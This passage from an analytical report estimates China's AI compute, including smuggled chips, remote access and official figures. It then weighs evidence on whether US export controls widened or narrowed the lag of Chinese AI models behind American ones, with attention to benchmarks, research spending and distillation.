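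Epoch AI averaged the two simulations to reach its final estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because errors in one simulation partly cancel errors in the other. That is reasonable if the errors are unrelated, but both simulations depend on what journalists found, and a few cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

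Epoch AI's estimate is higher than the others mainly because it assumes more powerful chips. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates about a quarter more chips than CNAS (169,000 against 136,000) but about 50% more compute. For 2025, it assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each worth around 2.5 H100e, and estimates 480,000 H100e, compared with Zakaria's 312,000. Epoch AI's mix is probably more accurate, since the Financial Times reported that Blackwells were the most sought-after chips on the Chinese grey market in summer 2025.

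Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on indictments. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. That would put over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate through Malaysia alone, although some of the servers may have been ordinary, non-AI servers.

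In *No Red Flags*, published in December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) made a larger claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They point out that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the gap mainly reflects goods that passed through other countries. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contained AI chips. But the average price rose sharply in 2026, and Nanos and colleagues give no period for their total, so it is weak evidence of how many of these chips China had by the end of 2025.

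### China's share of the world total

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute include 5, 10 and 15 percent. The lowest is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The estimate counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and excludes smuggled chips and remote access.

Zakaria's figures make it possible to add back what that definition excludes. Epoch AI puts the world total at about 20 million H100e, and the table uses its higher median for smuggling:

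| What the total includes | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Also other Chinese makers | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Also smuggled chips | 2.0 million | 10% |
| Also remote access | 3.1 million | 15% |

So definitions alone can nearly triple China's share without any disagreement about how many chips exist.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, reports that since 2022 about 10 percent of AI compute has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States. This method counts chips by location and may include some smuggled chips that sales records miss, because Chinese customs can record the arrival of a server that another country never recorded as leaving for China. The match with the table is encouraging but inexact, because the customs figure, published in October 2026,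 covers a period that runs past 2025.

The published 15 percent comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of more than 500 large systems, which put 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. It counts systems by location and stops in early 2025. The figure does not account for remote access, so its match with the last row is a coincidence. Part of the difference between it and the later 10 percent is probably a real decline in China's share. Epoch AI finds that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time, and five American companies raised their combined share of the world total from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

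The rest of the difference may come from which systems each estimate counts. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The 15 percent figure would be too low if the data omit Chinese systems and too high if they omit American ones. A fall from 15 to 10 percent is therefore plausible, but the two figures aren't enough to determine its size.

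### Official Chinese figures

The Chinese government publishes totals of its own, in exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second). Its figure for June 2025 was 788 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit rate, so one exaFLOPS is worth about 1,000 H100e and the official total comes to

$$\frac{788 \times 10^{18}}{1.0 \times 10^{15}} \approx 790{,}000\ \text{H100e}.$$

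A reader's comment under Zakaria's article gives a figure of 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025, citing a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. The same conversion gives about 1.6 million H100e, which is between the table's figures of 1.4 million without smuggled chips and 2.0 million with them. Those are the right figures to compare it with because official figures exclude data centres abroad.

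The match is weak evidence because the comment doesn't give the precision. If the 1,590 refers to 8-bit operations, the total is only 800,000 H100e, and China added almost nothing in six months. Officials don't always use 16-bit figures. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaFLOPS for 2025 at 32-bit precision.

The growth is also suspiciously fast. If both figures are at 16 bits, China added 800,000 H100e in half a year. Huawei's production and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling come to about 1.06 million H100e for the whole of 2025. Legal H20 sales had largely stopped in April, so about three quarters of that total would have had to arrive after June. Wider reporting, or older chips that data centres only switched on then, probably explain some of the increase.

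### The projected lead in new compute

The largest estimates of the US–China gap compare the compute added in a year rather than the total each country has. The Institute for Progress projects a 21- to 49-fold American advantage, but only for compute made in 2026, and assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The total compute located in the US is only about seven times the total located in China.

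Even if the United States adds far more compute than China, its lead in total compute takes time to change. If the United States doubled its compute in a year and added 21 times as much as China, its total would rise from about 7 times China's to about 11 times.

The estimate of a 21-fold advantage assumes no smuggling. If smugglers moved as much compute in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, they would add 480,000 H100e to the 880,000 Epoch AI expects from Huawei, and the advantage would fall to about 14-fold. Smuggling aside, the lower end of the institute's range fits Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

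H200 sales would have a much larger effect. If their quantity is unlimited, the institute expects the American advantage in 2026-made compute to fall to between 4.0 and 1.3 times at 8 bits, or between 6.7 and 2.1 times if American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic. Its summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2 rather than 1.3. The result depends mainly on how many chips China buys. Unlike the baseline, these scenarios also assume that China smuggles some Blackwells, so H200 sales don't account for the entire drop.

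But they must account for most of it. McGuire estimates that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as one H100e, so those exports alone would exceed Zakaria's estimate of all the compute China had by the end of 2025, including remote access.

### Horinger and the largest American sites

China's compute is also spread over smaller sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the country's three largest. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the servers could draw. They then combined the power estimate with Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside. They excluded one group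 of buildings because it had too little cooling for modern AI servers.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site in China has 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Those figures are for the autumn of 2026, however. At the end of 2025, only one building at Horinger was running, with 19,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI estimates that the largest American site had reached 300,000 H100e by June 2025, so Horinger had at most 6 percent as much at the end of the year. The American site also had more than twice the 128,000 H100e that Corvino estimated for all dedicated training in China.

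Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company alone had about 1.7 million H100e, compared with about 2 million in all of China.

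## Whether the controls widened or narrowed the gap between US and Chinese models

On most broad tests in mid-2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones, no further behind than in 2025. Chinese developers had far less compute, partly because of the controls. So the controls probably lengthened the lag, perhaps by only a few months, but nobody can measure the effect directly.

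### Growth in training compute

In January 2025 Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute inside and outside China. It started with 2,361 models and kept those that ranked among the ten largest training runs in their group when they came out. From these it kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. It inferred compute from benchmark scores for 11 important models that had no estimate, and this made little difference to the results.

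Training compute for the leading Chinese models had grown 2.9 times a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 times a year elsewhere. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese developers would need about two years to match the level others had already reached. At 2.9 times a year, that implies a gap of about $2.9^2 \approx 8$ times.

The growth rates depend on the statistical choices:

| Method | China, per year | Elsewhere, per year | Yearly growth of the gap |
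|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's preferred fit | 2.9× | 4.8× | 66% |
| Largest model only, instead of the top ten | 3.1× | 4.2× | 35% |
| Fit with the best score on a standard statistical criterion | 3.5× | 4.3× | 23% |

The gap was growing in every version of Epoch AI's analysis, so the study is good evidence that the gap widened, but it is poor evidence about why. In the preferred fit, the Chinese trend slows in October 2021, a year before the first rule. In the version with 3.5-fold growth, the break comes in April 2021. However, Epoch AI allowed each trend at most one break, so an early slowdown could hide a later one that the controls did cause.

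Epoch AI's later estimates give a much larger gap for 2025, at least between the biggest training runs. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September, at 1.5 × 10^25, a 33-fold difference. Qwen3-Max used less compute than OpenAI's GPT-4 did in 2023 (2.1 × 10^25). But Epoch AI marks the Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max figures as speculative, and Grok 4 was probably an inefficient model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute, only 4.4 times as much as Qwen3-Max used, though the GPT-5 estimate is also speculative.

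Companies also use their chips for more than training runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses with low confidence that the gap in overall compute hadn't changed much, even though the gap in training compute had grown.

### How far behind Chinese models were

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, giving more credit for difficult ones. Epoch AI measures the lag in months by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and finding how long ago the best American score was no higher. The lag averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, and never fell below four months. In data through December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

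Estimates for 2026 vary more, mostly because they rely on different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI (2026) put the model eight months behind, whereas the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report implied about two months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78 percent.

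Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are probably a better guide. CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, but it committed to its list of tests in advance, which makes cherry-picking harder. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models, which anyone can download, trailing closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries.

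*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that the best open models of 2026 trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model must carry out a long plan.

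In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest American models at front-end coding. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On a preliminary ECI score, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

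Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

The smallest gap comes from Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Citing Stanford's AI Index, The Next Web (2026) gives the best American model 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464, and calls this a gap of 2.7 percent. The percentage means little, because the zero point of an Arena score is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model

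$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-39/400}} \approx 56\%$$

of the time. In May 2023 the lead was over 300 points, according to Fortune (2026), which corresponds to about 85 percent. So Chinese models clearly caught up in popularity. But voters also prefer GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the two are nearly six ECI points apart, or roughly half a year of American progress at the pace of 2025. Votes on everyday questions can't detect much of the difference between strong models.

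| Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | 2023–2025 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| UK AISI, hacking, open models | Most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, ECI, open models | Early 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| UK AISI, hacking, open models | Mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |

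All these lags measure the time since American models were as good as the Chinese ones are now, not how far the leaders have moved since. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a much stronger model called Mythos Preview in April 2026. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will match it in March 2027, 11 months later. China can therefore be 11 months behind by this measure even though Kimi K3 is five months behind by the earlier one.

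### Evidence that the controls held China back

Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. He added that Chinese companies were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). At the same event, Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), said that the gap between US and Chinese models might be widening. His reason was that American companies keep many of their models unreleased, which isn't evidence about chips.

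In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that without the controls, Huawei could have expanded fully and DeepSeek would already have released its R2 and V4 models. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips gives this some support, since the company would have had less reason to try them if it could have bought enough Nvidia chips. McGuire's low estimate of Huawei's output also supports the argument, because it implies that domestic chips could not replace those the controls blocked.

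Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further and calls the controls "incredibly successful". The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial stake in restricting them. It argues that Chinese labs stayed close through talent, smuggled chips, overseas data centres and "distillation" (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Anthropic thinks the US lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if the US closed those routes. But it attributes Chinese failures to the controls and Chinese successes largely to loopholes, so its argument would fit almost any result.

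Lack of money is another explanation for the shortage. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million over roughly comparable 12-month periods. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips, those two companies could not have afforded anything close to OpenAI's supply. Anthropic's paper concedes that Chinese labs lack revenue and capital as well as chips. But lack of money explains little about the shortage at Alibaba, which can afford to buy far more.

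### Evidence that the controls backfired

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia has a financial interest in the sales, but the argument is reasonable. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from someone else, and its money then pays for the next generation of Chinese chips. Huawei's near-doubling of output in 2026 fits his argument.

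Even so, Huawei's share of the two companies' combined compute stayed tiny. China was also subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, and in 2025 its regulators restricted imports of the H20 even though Washington was willing to allow them. Huawei would probably have had some protection whatever the United States did.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), written without Nvidia's commercial interest, also argues that the controls had limited effect. It points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba built highly capable models anyway, and says that Zhipu's GLM-5 relied entirely on Chinese chips. The GLM-5 result would be impressive if true. But in November 2026 a source told Reuters that new limits on overseas computing could delay Zhipu's next flagship model into 2027, which suggests that the company still needs American chips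 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

The Brookings argument also assumes that AI progress had plateaued by February 2026. Two months later, UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Some critics add that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive. DeepSeek developed methods that save a lot of compute, but efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps Chinese developers more than American ones. Because DeepSeek publishes its work, an American lab can apply the same methods with ten times the compute. Epoch AI also points out that testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important ones, including reasoning models.

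### Effects on experiments and on serving users

Lennart Heim argues in a RAND commentary that the gap between models is small because a national shortage of compute hardly limits any single model. He compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still build a flagship product, but it can't make as many or try out as many new designs. Likewise, a Chinese developer can gather enough chips for one good model but still lack the chips to run many experiments or serve many users.

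Denain and Wu's figures support him. Final training runs took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 22.6 percent of MiniMax's and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating data and models that the companies never released. Applying those shares to the totals gives:

| Spending | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
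| Other research compute | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs and 41 times as much on everything else. The ratios for Z.ai are 18 and 24. The uncertainties are large and the figures measure dollars, not operations, but in both cases the gap is wider outside final training runs, as Heim expects. Lin's remark that daily demand takes up most of the available compute supports the part of Heim's argument about serving users.

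Heim also thought the controls might have a greater effect later, as training moved to larger clusters. He estimated that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, along with the extra power and engineering to run them.

His short-term forecast that China would match American models during 2025 was wrong, though the error favours the case for the controls. A harder problem for his view is that fewer experiments should eventually produce worse models, yet the lag has not grown steadily over three years of data. Either the effect is slow or Chinese developers are learning what they need from other people's experiments.

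### Learning from American models

Distillation probably best explains how Chinese developers stayed close to US models with so little compute. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic traced more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax. Epoch AI thinks these exchanges may have supplied 100 billion tokens of training data, while DeepSeek's R1 model has been distilled successfully with about 4 billion tokens.

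Distillation works better for some abilities than others. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on R1's answers, scored 83.9 percent on the mathematics benchmark MATH, compared with R1's 97.3. On the harder AIME competition problems, it scored 28.9 percent, compared with R1's 79.8. Distillation can therefore make a weaker model look close to its teacher on an easy test, which may partly explain why public benchmarks show smaller lags. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one.

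A rough model shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose that a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Let $G$ be the American advantage in compute, $s$ the extra efficiency that Chinese developers get from copying, $c$ the yearly growth of American training compute and $a$ the yearly improvement in algorithms. The lag in years is then

$$L = \frac{\ln(G/s)}{\ln(c \times a)}.$$

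A large gap in compute is compatible with a small gap between models. If the compute gap were tenfold, compute grew 4.8-fold a year (Epoch AI's rate) and algorithms became, for illustration, three times as efficient each year, China would be about ten months behind with no benefit from copying. If copying doubled its efficiency, the lag would be about seven months, the same as the ECI average.

### What would have happened without the controls

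The same formula suggests why the effect of the controls is so hard to see. Doubling the compute gap adds

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(4.8 \times 3)} \approx 0.26\ \text{years},$$

or about three months. If algorithms didn't improve at all, it would add five. The ECI lag moved between 4 and 14 months in three years, so controls that doubled the American advantage could easily disappear in the noise. A steady lag is what one would see if the controls had done nothing, but it is also what one would see if they had offset some other Chinese gain, such as better distillation.

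No one can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls. The nearest substitute is to compare models from before and after the rules, but the rules took effect in stages. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it 14 months after the October 2023 rules barred exports of those chips to China. Most Chinese models in the 2023–2025 ECI average therefore provide little evidence about the effect of the tighter rules.

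Models from 2026 are a better test because their developers relied more on chips acquired under those rules. But many of those chips were American too. Anthropic cites government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asia. The success of these models is therefore evidence of how the controls worked as the United States enforced them, leaks included, and doesn't show that Chinese developers can do without American hardware.

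In November 2026 the United States began restricting that overseas access, while OpenAI and Anthropic were getting better at blocking distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent also announced a delay to its next model.

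These delays are the most direct sign so far that both compute and access to American models matter. The effects of the two are hard to separate because both restrictions tightened at almost the same time. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain why GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule. Moonshot's doubling is a forecast from people familiar with the company, which wants the rule removed.
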